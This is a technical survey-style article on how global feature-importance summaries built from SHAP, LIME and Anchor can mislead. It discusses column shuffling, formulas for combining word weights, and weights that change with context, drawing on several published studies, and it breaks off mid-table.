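On the data, the mean absolute SHAP value is 0 for $x_1$ and ½ for $x_2$. These values wrongly suggest that the function uses $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$, when $x_1$ alone determines the score at all four points. An analyst who dropped $x_1$ could no longer distinguish (1, 0) from (−1, 0), although their scores are −1 and 1.

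Conditional SHAP gets this example right, giving −1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ at (1, 0), but it can give nonzero scores to features the classifier doesn't use, as in the toy spam filter.

### Shuffling the columns

To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data table independently, computing SHAP values for the shuffled rows, and averaging their absolute values. Shuffling breaks the links between features, so any observed value of one feature can appear with any observed value of another. They call the distribution of the shuffled rows the extended distribution. In the example, a quarter of the shuffled rows are corners, where the SHAP value of $x_1$ is ±2, so its mean absolute value rises from 0 to ½.

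Their first theorem shows that a feature's SHAP value is exactly 0 at every combination in the extended distribution if and only if the function does not depend on the feature at any of them. The real data are among these combinations, so discarding a feature that scores 0 at all of them is safe.

The proof splits a SHAP value into two parts. Each term of the SHAP formula is the expected score with the feature known, minus the expected score without it. Let $A$ be the weighted average of the first kind and $B$ the weighted average of the second, so that the SHAP value is $A-B$. The argument then runs as follows:

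1. $B$ never looks at the feature. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, $A$ equals $B$, so $A$ doesn't depend on the feature either.
2. The step from $f$ to $A$ is linear, and it turns functions that ignore the feature into functions that ignore it.
3. This step also loses no information, so no two functions have the same $A$. If there are finitely many combinations, it follows that every $A$ that ignores the feature comes from an $f$ that ignores it.

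The third step is the hardest because the averages that make up $A$ don't generally commute, meaning that their order matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use Lie theory, which studies families of operations like these, to write all of them as triangular matrices at once. One of the averages, with all features known, is $f$ itself. With $d$ features, it adds $1/d$ to every diagonal entry, and no other average subtracts anything. A triangular matrix without zeros on its diagonal is invertible, so no information about $f$ is lost. The argument fails on the data alone, because in the example $A$ is 0 at all four points and its dependence on $x_1$ is visible only at the corners.

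Scores in practice are often small but not zero, and the second theorem covers this case. Suppose $f$ takes values between 0 and 1, and the analyst uses the extended distribution both to fill in absent features and to choose the inputs. If a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is then at most $\epsilon$, some function that ignores the feature matches $f$ with a mean squared error below $d^2\epsilon$. The bound includes $d^2$ because recovering $f$ from $A$ can magnify an error by a factor of $d$.

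The theorem adds nothing unless $\epsilon$ is below $1/(4d^2)$, because a constant function already matches any function between 0 and 1 with a mean squared error of at most ¼. The score must therefore be below 0.0025 with 10 features, and below about 0.00004 with the 79 features of the mortality model described earlier. The bound covers the worst case, and the true error may be far smaller.

The theorem also bounds only the average error over shuffled rows, many of which may be unrealistic. If only 1% of the shuffled rows resembled real cases, the error on real cases could be a hundred times the bound.

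A third theorem applies to KernelSHAP, the most popular way of approximating SHAP values. Computing these values exactly requires considering every subset of the features, so KernelSHAP estimates them with a weighted linear regression. Nobody has proved how close its estimates are to the true values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid the question by showing that, with enough data, the estimates approach a combination of the same averages, to which the same proof applies. A small KernelSHAP score on shuffled data therefore gives the same guarantee, plus an error term for how far the estimates are from that limit. The analyst only has to shuffle the columns before calling the existing software.

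Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend the method as a first choice for discarding features, because better ones exist. They also found that most scientists who use mean absolute SHAP values concentrate on the features with the highest scores, and that few discard the rest.

### What a large score shows

The theorems give no such guarantee for high scores. In the example, the mean absolute SHAP value of $x_2$ is ½ both before and after shuffling. The function does use $x_2$, since moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) changes its output from −1 to 3, but (1, 1) never occurs in the data. A high score shows that the function uses the feature for some of the combinations of values that SHAP evaluates, but those combinations may not occur in the data.

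Trained models also behave this way. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) simulated an outcome that depended on one feature, $x_1$. They trained a random forest on $x_1$ and a second feature that had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. In regions with data, the forest learned to rely on $x_1$. In regions without data, its predictions depended on both features, because each tree used values from whichever nearby data its splits reached.

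They also simulated an outcome with ten features, five of which had equal effects, and correlated two of those five. They measured a feature's importance by how much accuracy fell when they shuffled its values. For random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair scored higher than the other three, and often higher than a feature with a 20% larger effect. Linear models ranked the features correctly because they extend the same straight line beyond the data.

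Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, argue that SHAP shares this problem. One version of their remedy predicts each feature from the others and shuffles only the part that the others don't predict. It does this on a transformed scale that keeps the new values within the observed range. Unlike column shuffling, this method keeps the new points close to the data.

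Shuffling only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict gives better evidence about realistic inputs, but a low score can mislead in another way. If two columns are copies of each other, each perfectly predicts the other, so there is nothing left to shuffle and both score zero, even if the classifier relies entirely on one of them. Shuffling a whole column would break the match between the copies and reveal which one the classifier uses. That is a reason to shuffle whole columns when deciding which features to discard, even though this creates unrealistic inputs, and to shuffle only the unpredictable part when studying what drives realistic predictions.

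High scores can also mislead when the inputs are realistic. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and only $X_3$ influences the outcome directly. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two add nothing to a prediction. But Shapley values also count the orderings in which $X_1$ or $X_2$ comes before $X_3$, so together those two features get 39% of the credit for explaining the outcome.

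### Credit for features that play no part in a prediction

The chain has correlated features, but SHAP can also credit the wrong features when all of them are independent and the computation is exact. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, show this with a function that switches between two linear formulas:

$$f=\begin{cases}a_1x_1+a_2x_2 & \text{if } x_6\le 0\\ a_3x_3+a_4x_4 & \text{if } x_6>0.\end{cases}$$

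For an input with $x_6\le0$, changing $x_3$ slightly or drastically makes no difference to the score. But in half of the orderings SHAP adds $x_3$ before $x_6$, at a point where the second formula is still possible. If the two cases are equally common, the SHAP values are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac34\,a_1(x_1-E[X_1]),\qquad \phi_3=\tfrac14\,a_3(x_3-E[X_3]).$$

With equal coefficients, the idle feature gets more credit than the active one whenever it is more than three times as far from its average as the active one is from its own.

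Whether this is an error depends on what the score is used to claim. SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the average prediction, and $x_3$ does affect the prediction one would expect before knowing $x_6$. A feature that the function ignores everywhere still gets zero, so a nonzero bar for $x_3$ in a chart of the whole dataset correctly shows that the function uses it. It would be wrong to tell someone with $x_6\le0$ that $x_3$ contributed to their result, or to claim that the model uses $x_3$ for people like them.

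LIME can produce the same error if its altered copies fall on both sides of the switch. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) instead fills in absent features with values close to the input, so that distant parts of the function matter less.

Amoukou and Brunel tested the methods on this function with all coefficients equal to 1. For each input, they left out the switch and checked whether the two highest-ranked features were the two in use. SHAP was right 41% of the time and LIME 53%. The SHAP figure is surprisingly low, because under the formulas above and with the uniformly distributed features they used, exact SHAP values should put the features in use in about 80% of the top two places. SHAP does misplace credit, but the experiment probably overstates how much.

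Their own method, R-LOCO, was right 97% of the time. It trains one model on all the features and others that each leave out one feature, then records how much each case's error grows when each feature is left out. It then clusters cases with similar records and gives each case its cluster's average. In a harder simulation with interactions, its accuracy fell to 67%, but was 94% when it was given the correct clusters.

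R-LOCO would also get the four-point example right, because it never evaluates the function away from the data. A model fitted without $x_1$ can't distinguish −1 from 1, while one fitted without $x_2$ performs just as well as before. But leaving out a feature that has a close substitute barely reduces performance, so the original classifier may still use a feature with a low R-LOCO score.

Amoukou and Brunel point out that R-LOCO also fails when the sign of $x_1$ decides whether $x_2$ raises or lowers the output. The squared errors are the same in both cases, so R-LOCO can't separate them. Amoukou and Brunel suggest adding the signed changes to the records.

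### Reading a score as an effect

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if an attribution method is complete and linear, a score of zero does not imply that changing the feature would leave the output unchanged. Nor does a positive score imply that raising the feature would raise the output, though many people read scores in these ways. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's rate of change along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

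When a model uses a single feature, completeness forces that feature's attribution to be $f(x)-E[f(X)]$. Suppose a model predicts risk from age alone and gives everyone between 60 and 70 a risk of 20%, while the average risk is 10%. A 65-year-old's age gets an attribution of +10 percentage points, although being a year older or younger would not change the prediction. If the average were 20%, the attribution would be zero, even if risk climbed steeply through 20% at 65. Changing the model's predictions for people under 40 moves the average, and with it the attribution at 65, without changing its predictions for anyone near 65.

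The theorem generalises this. For any behaviour near an input and any number, some model has both that behaviour and that number as its attribution. So no rule based on the attribution alone can reliably distinguish one behaviour from another, and in the worst case such a rule does no better than a coin toss. The theorem assumes that the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions, which neural networks can represent, and that some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood of the input.

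This is compatible with the guarantee for shuffled data, because many scores together can show something that one score can't. In the age example, a score of zero at 65 means only that the risk at that age is average, but a score of zero at every age means that the risk is constant.

A worst-case result doesn't show how well attributions work on ordinary models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they shifted single features by up to a tenth of their range and recorded the outputs. They then tried to predict from the attributions whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well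 on images.

The first test is somewhat unfair to SHAP because it relies on the sign of the SHAP value, which can mislead even for a linear model, as in the hotel example. This objection applies less to the second test, which uses only the size. Neither test uses averages over many inputs, so the experiment doesn't show how often a short bar in a global chart is misleading.

### How likely are such functions in trained models?

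The four-point function looks contrived, and it is easy to see how contrived it has to be. Suppose a model fits the four points perfectly and its score at the corners is some multiple of $x_1$. The mean absolute SHAP values on the data then depend on that multiple:

| Score at the corners | How the model treats unfamiliar inputs | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-x_1$ | Continues the pattern in the data | 0.5 | 0 |
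| 0 | Falls back to the average | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| $3x_1$ | Reverses the pattern and triples it | 0 | 0.5 |

The multiple has to lie between 2.6 and 3.4 to hide 90% of the proper score of $x_1$. False credit for $x_2$ arises much more easily, since it only requires that the model not continue the pattern. This fits Hooker and Mentch's finding that the usual error in trained forests and networks was to overrate correlated features. An accidental zero for an important feature is probably rare in a model with few features. With many features, more of the combinations that SHAP uses are absent from the data, so an accidental zero is more likely. Borgonovo and colleagues knew of no systematic study before their own of how strongly these absent combinations affect SHAP.

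Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, reply to the charge that the known failures are artificial. They prove that there are arbitrarily many functions for which SHAP gives zero to a feature that matters at some input and a nonzero score to one that doesn't. Some of these functions are smooth and never change abruptly. In their simplest example there are two yes-or-no features, and all four combinations are equally common:

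| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1-6\alpha$ |
| 0 | 1 | $1+2\alpha$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), changing $x_1$ changes the output but changing $x_2$ doesn't. Yet the SHAP value is 0 for $x_1$ and $\alpha$ for $x_2$, and $\alpha$ can be arbitrarily large. Averaging absolute values over inputs removes the zero, because $x_1$ has nonzero SHAP values elsewhere. The averages are $\alpha$ for $x_1$ and $2\alpha$ for $x_2$. The example therefore undermines explanations of single predictions more than global scores. It shows that such functions exist, but not that training tends to produce them.

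Assuming the model is simple would rule out many of the bad cases. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows the functions the model could be to a less complex set. They prove that a SHAP explanation is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Like the results of Létoffé and colleagues, this concerns one explanation at a time.

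The probability of such a function arising by chance matters less when someone has a reason to build one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that Slack and co-authors used SHAP's reliance on unrealistic inputs to make an unfair model look fair. If the developer of a lending model wants to hide the model's use of ethnicity, a short bar for ethnicity computed on the original data is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

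## How does the formula for combining word weights change the list of important words?

Text classifiers are harder to summarise than models of medical data, because they handle tens of thousands of different words and any one text contains only a few of them. Analysts usually combine each word's attributions into a single score and look at the top ten or twenty words. Some words occur thousands of times more often than others, so the list depends heavily on how the formula treats frequency.

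### A score for choosing examples

The best-known formula comes from the original LIME paper, but Ribeiro and colleagues didn't design it for making lists of words. They wanted to pick a few explained predictions for someone without time to read hundreds, so that the examples covered many important words without repeating each other. They gave word $j$ the score

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|},$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the word's LIME weight in text $i$, or zero if the explanation of that text doesn't include it. A set of examples is worth the total score of all the words that appear in at least one of its explanations. Their procedure, submodular pick, keeps adding whichever example raises this total most. It always reaches at least 63% of the best possible total.

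The score worked well for choosing examples. People who compared the two newsgroup classifiers described earlier chose the better one more often when they saw examples selected by submodular pick than when they saw random ones. In another test, people marked words that the classifier shouldn't use. After three rounds they had removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random examples, and the retrained classifiers did better on the web pages. Neither test shows whether the score ranks words correctly.

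### Three formulas applied to three words

van der Linden and colleagues did test the order, and compared the score with two alternatives. Ranking words by $I_j$ assumes that words that occur more often have more effect on the classifier. (The square root makes no difference to the ranking.) They expected this to favour common words such as "the" and "is", whose tiny weights add up over many texts.

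The first alternative is the average weight per text,

$$I^{\text{avg}}_j=\frac{\sum_i|W_{ij}|}{n_j},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of texts in which the word's weight isn't zero. This assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. If a word is decisive in posts about sport and irrelevant in posts about cars, each car post that mentions it lowers its average.

The other alternative assumes that an important word points to one class. It starts from the square-root score within each class, $I_{cj}$, which sums only over texts that the classifier put in class $c$. Dividing by the total over all classes gives the word's share in each class, $p_{cj}$. The entropy $H_j=-\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj}$ is zero if everything falls in one class and highest if the shares are equal. The final score is

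$$I^{H}_j=\left(1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\right)I_j.$$

A word seen only once is always perfectly concentrated, so ranking by concentration alone would put it at the top of the list. Multiplying by $I_j$ prevents this.

Suppose a classifier sorts posts into 20 newsgroups. The word "the" has a weight of 0.01 in each of 400 posts, spread evenly over the groups. "Hockey" has a weight of 0.3 in each of 10 posts, all in the hockey group. "Zamboni", the name of a machine that smooths the ice, occurs in one post and has a weight of 0.35.

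| Formula | "the" | "hockey" | "zamboni" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the sum | 2.00 | 1.73 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Weighted by class concentration | 0 | 1.73 | 0.59 |
| Square root of the summed squares | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

Each of the first three formulas ranks a different word first. *NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2019) presents the fourth as LIME's own score, although Ribeiro and colleagues did not square the weights. Squaring them moves "the" from first place to last.

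Ahern and colleagues also proposed a formula for weights whose scales differ between texts. Before averaging, it multiplies each weight by its share of the total weight in its own explanation. A weight of 0.3 counts as 0.15 if the weights in that explanation add up to 0.6, but as only 0.03 if they add up to 3. In a test on a classifier of handwritten digits, 83 people compared pictures of the important pixels, and this formula got 939 of their 1,660 votes against 438 for the runner-up. These votes are evidence that the formula's results look plausible to people, not that they are faithful to the classifier. Because the formula still takes an average, a feature that appears in only one explanation can rank first.

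### Deleting words in order of rank

van der Linden and colleagues compared their three formulas on two classifiers. One was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word. They trained it to tell positive from negative sentences, using 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, and it was right 85% of the time. The other was a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of words. It sorted about 20,000 posts into the 20 newsgroups with an accuracy of about 75%.

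For each formula, they ranked all the words and then deleted words from every test text in that order, up to 20 from a review sentence and 50 from a post. If $f$ is the probability of the class the classifier originally predicted, and $x^{(k)}$ is the text without its $k$ highest-ranked words, the result for one text is

$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\bigl[f(x)-f(x^{(k)})\bigr].$$

For example, if the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.6 after one deletion and 0.5 after two, the result at $K=2$ is (0 + 0.3 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.23. The final score is the average of these results over all test texts. A higher score means the top-ranked words have more influence on the prediction.

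Deleting words by summed score barely beat deleting them at random in either task, and the first few deletions had no more effect than random ones. The other two formulas did much better. The average was slightly ahead on the reviews, and the class-concentration formula was ahead by more on the newsgroups. Comparing the sizes of those leads tells us little, because, as *Normalized AOPC* (2024) points out, the highest and lowest results a classifier can get on this measure depend on the classifier.

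van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the best formula depends on the number of classes. With two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so each explanation covers both. With 20 classes, LIME explains only the predicted one, and a word's average falls with every post from a group where it doesn't matter. Dropping the signs may also put the class-concentration formula at a disadvantage on the reviews. When "great" occurs in a review that the classifier judges negative, it counts against that verdict, but its absolute weight is added to the total for the negative class. The word then looks less concentrated than it is.

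### Texts with missing words

A classifier trained on complete reviews gets no training on reviews with their ten most informative words removed. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that its output on such a text depends partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights. They imagine a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing any word with a blank produces the same input, which never occurred in training. The training data therefore doesn't determine the classifier's score for the blank, but the measured importance of every word depends on that score.

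Hase and colleagues accept that the deletion caused the drop in that classifier's score, but they object to people taking the drop to show what the classifier has learned to treat as evidence. They propose also training the classifier on texts with most of their words removed, which lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of training part of the definition of a faithful attribution. Such training doesn't help an auditor judge an existing classifier, because retraining produces a different one.

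Comparing each ranking with random deletion only partly solves the problem. Both remove the same number of words, but removing a review's adjectives may make it less like the classifier's training data than removing a random mixture of words would. However, the better formulas were already well ahead after the first few deletions, when the texts were still close to real reviews, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

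The measure also does little to penalise rare words. Putting "zamboni" first does not lower the ranking's score, because it affects only one post, where "zamboni" may well be the right word to delete. In every other post, the procedure moves on to the next word on the list. A ranking can therefore score well even if its top ten words each occur once and reveal almost nothing about the classifier.

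### Separating anchors from noise

In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) studied the same problem with Anchor, a later method from the developers of LIME. Anchor keeps one word of a text in place while a language model randomly replaces others. If the classifier's decision stays the same often enough, the word is an anchor. The method doesn't check how often the decision would stay the same if that word were replaced too, so even "the" can qualify when a prediction is hard to change.

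Mor and colleagues treat such cases as noise. A sum favours function words, because they occur so often that the times they are wrongly chosen as anchors add up. An average favours rare words, because a word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor gets the highest possible score.

Their correction assumes that each anchor is genuine with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise a false alarm. False alarms should hit words in proportion to how often those words occur as non-anchors, so the formula subtracts the expected number. If $a_w$ is word $w$'s share of all anchors and $b_w$ its share of all non-anchors, the score is

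$$q_w=\frac1\alpha\,a_w-\Bigl(\frac1\alpha-1\Bigr)b_w.$$

They set $\alpha$ to ½, which makes the score $2a_w-b_w$. Suppose a set of toy reviews contains 1,000 anchors and 20,000 non-anchors:

| Word | Times an anchor | Times not an anchor | Average | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 40 | 1,960 | 0.02 | 8% − 9.8% = −1.8% |
| "broke" | 20 | 30 | 0.40 | 4% − 0.15% = 3.85% |
| "tipping" | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.2% − 0% = 0.2% |

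The sum would put "the" first and the average would put "tipping" first, but the correction favours "broke".

Mor and colleagues tested the formulas on two sets of tweets and two sets of Amazon reviews, with three kinds of classifier. The corrected formula found the most influential words soonest. The summed score did almost as well and the average did worst, which is nearly the opposite of what van der Linden and colleagues found.

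The two experiments used different explanation methods, but much of the reversal probably comes from their different deletion measures. Mor and colleagues deleted only the top 20 words on each list, so texts containing none of those words stayed unchanged. In the newsgroup example, suppose the LIME weights for the 1,000 posts correctly predict the effect of deleting a word. Deleting "the" everywhere then lowers the average probability by 0.004, deleting "hockey" by 0.003, and deleting "zamboni" by 0.00035. These numbers are the summed weights divided by the number of posts, so ranking words by the sum is bound to do well on this measure. Frequency matters much less when every text loses the same number of words, as in the earlier experiment.

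So the two experiments don't establish that one formula is best. The sum is better for finding the words that move the classifier's outputs most over a whole dataset, and the average is better for finding the words that matter most where they occur. But the sum is reliable only if the small weights are accurate. If the 400 weights of "the" are noise, half of them positive and half negative, deleting the word has no effect on average, yet the sum of their absolute values is 4.

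Several lists may work better than one for someone interested in particular kinds of text. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a classifier that detects machine-written customer messages, and made a separate list for each thing a message can do, such as stating where a hotel should be. Deleting the words on these lists from messages lowered the classifier's score more than deleting the words on one global list, on both datasets and with both formulas tested. This may be partly because a specific list is more likely to contain words that occur in the message.

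### Are common words noise?

Mor and colleagues prefer their correction mainly because of the words it finds. For genuine toy reviews, as opposed to spam, the average produced oddities such as "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths". The sum and the correction shared six of their top ten words, including "not", "but" and "broke". The sum's other four were "the", "to", "this" and "was", while the correction's were "waste", "price", "would" and "only". The correction's list is more sensible, but their deletion measure hardly distinguished it from the sum's, so the preference rests largely on how plausible the words look.

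Another of their tests avoided the problem of missing words by using natural sentences. They wrote short sentences containing a top-ten word and added them to every text of the opposite class. Adding "It is just a small item" to spam reviews reduced the classifier's accuracy by 60%, but replacing "small" with "usual" made the reduction only 8%. Across eight such sentences, the listed words reduced accuracy by between 32% and 62%, and the substitutes reduced it by at most 8%. This is good evidence that the classifier relies on these words. It isn't evidence that the correction is better than the sum, because "small" is in the top ten of both lists and Mor and colleagues didn't test the words that appear in only one.

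Function words can also be real evidence. *Class Explanations* (Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2023) trained classifiers to tell which of Sweden's two main parties a parliamentary speech came from. One was a logistic regression, whose weights can be read without an attribution method. Its predictive words included "det" (the) and "också" (also) as well as "arbetslösa" (unemployed). Parties can differ in how often their speakers use such words, and a formula that moves all common words down the list would hide the classifier's use of that difference.

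A common word can also rank high because of the attribution method. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two language models on random strings of "table", "the" and full stops with random labels, so that no word was evidence for any label. Attribution methods still favoured some words or positions, and their biases differed on the same model, which suggests that part of the bias comes from the methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, LIME's bias towards particular words was only 0.03 for one model and 0.05 for the other, while plain gradients reached 0.30 for one of them. When "the" tops a list made from LIME weights, it is therefore more likely to be there because many small weights were added up than because LIME favours the word. Kamp and colleagues also ran sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests on another set of random strings, but the results were near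 zero for every method and didn't reveal the biases.

### Two lists for the Swedish parliament

Saynova and colleagues' main classifier was a version of BERT, a widely used language model, trained on speeches by Social Democrats and Moderates from 1993 to 2018. They had removed most names of people and parties from the speeches. The classifier was right about 78% of the time on test speeches, while two people who classified 100 speeches were right 58% and 56% of the time.

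They applied LIME to another 2,000 speeches, kept the ten words with the largest weights in each speech that the classifier got right, and used the sign of the weights to sort these words into a list for each party. After dropping words that appeared in only one or two speeches, they had 1,456 words for the Moderates and 1,334 for the Social Democrats. They ordered each list in two ways. The first used the average LIME weight over all of a word's occurrences, including those where it didn't make the top ten. The second used word embeddings instead of the weights, which represent words as points so that words used in similar ways lie close together. They ordered the words along the direction in which these points vary most, which happened to separate political vocabulary from everyday words.

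| Order | Top five for the Moderates |
|---|---|
| Average LIME weight | left-wing government, poverty alleviation, benefits dependency, of peace, able to work |
| Word embeddings | expenditure area, the budget bill, employment tax credit, unemployment insurance, tax increases |

The two top-five lists share no words. Both are lists a political scientist might expect, but only the LIME order depends on how strongly the classifier responds to each word. The embedding order shows which of the selected words are most specific to politics.

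That difference helps to explain why "budgetpropositionen" (the budget bill) came second for the Moderates and first for the Social Democrats in the embedding order. In the LIME order, it isn't in the top five for either party. Saynova and colleagues think the parties probably use the term in different contexts, which LIME can't show because it weights words individually. A word enters both lists if it is evidence for different parties in different speeches, and the embedding order can then place it near the top of both, however weak its effect. Readers can't tell from the embedding lists alone which party the term indicates or whether it has much effect.

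### What a list from correct predictions leaves out

The lists cover only the 1,599 of 2,000 speeches that the classifier got right, leaving out the 401 it got wrong. The classifier processed all 2,000 in the same way, without access to the true labels that determine whether a prediction is correct. Leaving out the errors makes the classifier look more sensible, because a word that mainly causes wrong predictions may not appear in the lists.

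Saynova and colleagues found that everyday words outweighed political ones in the explanations of 94% of the misclassified speeches and 88% of the correctly classified ones. Because the lists leave out the misclassified speeches, they slightly understate how much the classifier depends on everyday words. This bias could be much larger for a less accurate classifier. Saynova and colleagues note that their method also works on wrong predictions, where it could show which patterns are hard to classify.

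Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, studied a classifier that reads pathology reports and can decline to answer. To reach 97% accuracy on tumour type, it declined on 78% of reports, so a summary of correct predictions would have covered only about a fifth of them. The researchers instead summarised explanations for about 13,000 lung cancer reports and as many breast cancer reports, including errors and refusals. They found reports with conflicting evidence or too little information, and labels that the report's text didn't support. They also found overlapping classes. For example, squamous cell carcinoma is a kind of non-small cell carcinoma, but the training data treated the two as unrelated.

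## Does a word keep the same weight from one sentence to another?

Every formula for combining word weights gives each word one score. The more a word's weight varies from text to text, the less informative that score is. For example, "great" is praise in most reviews but not in "not great", so a classifier that gets both kinds of review right can't let the word have the same effect in each.

### How "great" gets a weight of zero

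Suppose a toy sentiment classifier gives "great" a score of 1, "not" a score of 0 and "not great" a score of −1. All other words count for nothing, and an empty text scores 0. If SHAP treats absent words as deleted, the weights in "not great" are

$$\phi_{\text{great}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(-1-0)\bigr]=0,\qquad \phi_{\text{not}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0-0)+(-1-1)\bigr]=-1.$$

"Great" raises the score by 1 if SHAP adds it first and lowers the score by 1 if SHAP adds it after "not". These effects cancel within a single explanation, giving "great" a weight of zero. Deleting the word would still raise the score from −1 to 0, so the zero does not mean that "great" makes no difference here.

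Suppose "great" occurs in ten reviews, eight times on its own and twice after "not". Its weight is 1 in eight reviews and 0 in two, so the average is 0.8, which is not its weight in any of them. Taking absolute values doesn't help, for the same reason as in the four-point example. The average doesn't show that the word sometimes lowers the score. It also depends on how often reviewers write "not great". If they had written it in five of the ten reviews, the average would be 0.5 for the same classifier.

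A word's weight can also change when its meaning doesn't. Suppose a different classifier gives a score of 1 to any text that contains "great", "superb" or both. "Great" then has a weight of 1 on its own and ½ next to "superb", because SHAP values have to add up to the score. Something similar can happen whenever the score is a probability, because it can't rise above 1 and each word in a review full of praise gets only a small share.

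### Replacing a weight with a range

ExSum, the framework that Zhou and colleagues used to test the "memorable" rule, describes words by ranges instead of single weights. A rule picks out a set of words $A$ and predicts that their attributions lie in a range $B$. Membership of $A$ can depend on the word itself, such as its part of speech, or on the rest of the sentence. Three measures show how good the rule is. If $u$ is a random word from a random text and $e(u)$ is its attribution, then for a rule with one fixed range they are

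$$\text{coverage}=P(u\in A),\qquad \text{validity}=P\bigl(e(u)\in B\mid u\in A\bigr),\qquad \text{sharpness}=P\bigl(e(u)\notin B\bigr).$$

Coverage is how many words the rule applies to, and validity is how often their attributions fall in the range it predicts. Sharpness is needed because a wide enough range guarantees perfect validity. One minus the sharpness is how often a random word's attribution falls in the range, which is the validity to expect by chance.

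The "memorable" rule scores as follows before and after Zhou and colleagues loosened it:

| | Range 0.48 to 1 | Range −0.01 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Validity | 3.1% | 90.4% |
| Sharpness | 99.8% | 28.6% |
| Validity expected by chance | 0.2% | 71.4% |

Very positive words reach 0.48 about fifteen times as often as random words do, so the rule has some basis, but it is still wrong 97% of the time. The looser rule is usually right, but a guess would usually be right too.

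### A sentiment classifier in nine rules

The classifier in this experiment was a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and it labelled 95.6% of film-review sentences correctly. Zhou and colleagues wrote their rules using the SHAP values for 300 sentences and tested the rules on another 1,910. They scaled the SHAP values so that the largest had a size of 1.

Only 64% of stop-word weights were within 0.05 of zero, although one would expect words such as "the" and "of" to have weights near zero. To reach 90% validity, Zhou and colleagues had to give different stop words different ranges, which on average ran from −0.07 to 0.12. They attribute the tilt towards positive values to the way SHAP hides words. Hiding "the" leaves an ungrammatical sentence, and this classifier scores ungrammatical sentences as more negative. Part of the weight of "the" therefore comes from the grammatical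 error that SHAP introduces by hiding it.

The weights of words with a strong sentiment were also hard to predict precisely. For strongly positive words, 90% validity required a range of 0.01 to 1, from which a reader can conclude little more than that the weight is positive. For weakly positive words, the range had to start at −0.11, so even the sign was uncertain. Strongly negative adjectives were more consistent. A range of −1 to −0.06 was correct for 91.6% of them, compared with 16.5% by chance.

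The weights of negation words were below 0.002 in 89.5% of cases, against 35% by chance, and were nearly always negative, whatever the sentiment of the word they modified. If the toy classifier's logic extended to other words, "not" would simply reverse the next word and so have a positive weight in "not bad". For the classifier studied here, "negation counts against a review" is a reasonable global claim about the sign of the weights, but not about their size.

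Together, the nine rules covered every word and had a validity of 89.4% on the test sentences, compared with about 74% expected by chance. Zhou and colleagues call this a crude understanding of the explanations, which seems right.

They also simulated an analyst who reads a few explanations and notes the range of weights seen for each word, plus a margin of 0.03. This is their closest test of whether words keep their weights. After one random explanation, the ranges were right for 41% of the same words in the test sentences, against 32% by chance. After 30 explanations, when the analyst has more than 500 ranges to remember, they were right for 78%, against 61% by chance. Knowing a word's weight in some sentences therefore helps only a little to predict its weight in others.

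### Average weights in a paraphrase task

A second classifier, based on BERT, judged whether two questions mean the same thing. Context is bound to matter here, because a word is evidence of a match only if the other question contains something similar. Zhou and colleagues used LIME on 500 examples to write eleven rules and tested them on about 40,000 others.

Zhou and colleagues' best rules for a word's weight take the other question into account. If a word appears in both questions, its two weights should be close, within about 0.07 of each other when the classifier judged the questions different and within 0.18 when it judged them the same. Words without a match had weights between −0.35 and 0.01 when the verdict was "different", but no range was useful when it was "same". Zhou and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "same" depends on all parts of both questions together, so the importance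 of each word depends on the exact sentence.

They compared these rules with a simpler set that predicts a range around each word's average weight:

| | Eleven written rules | One range per word |
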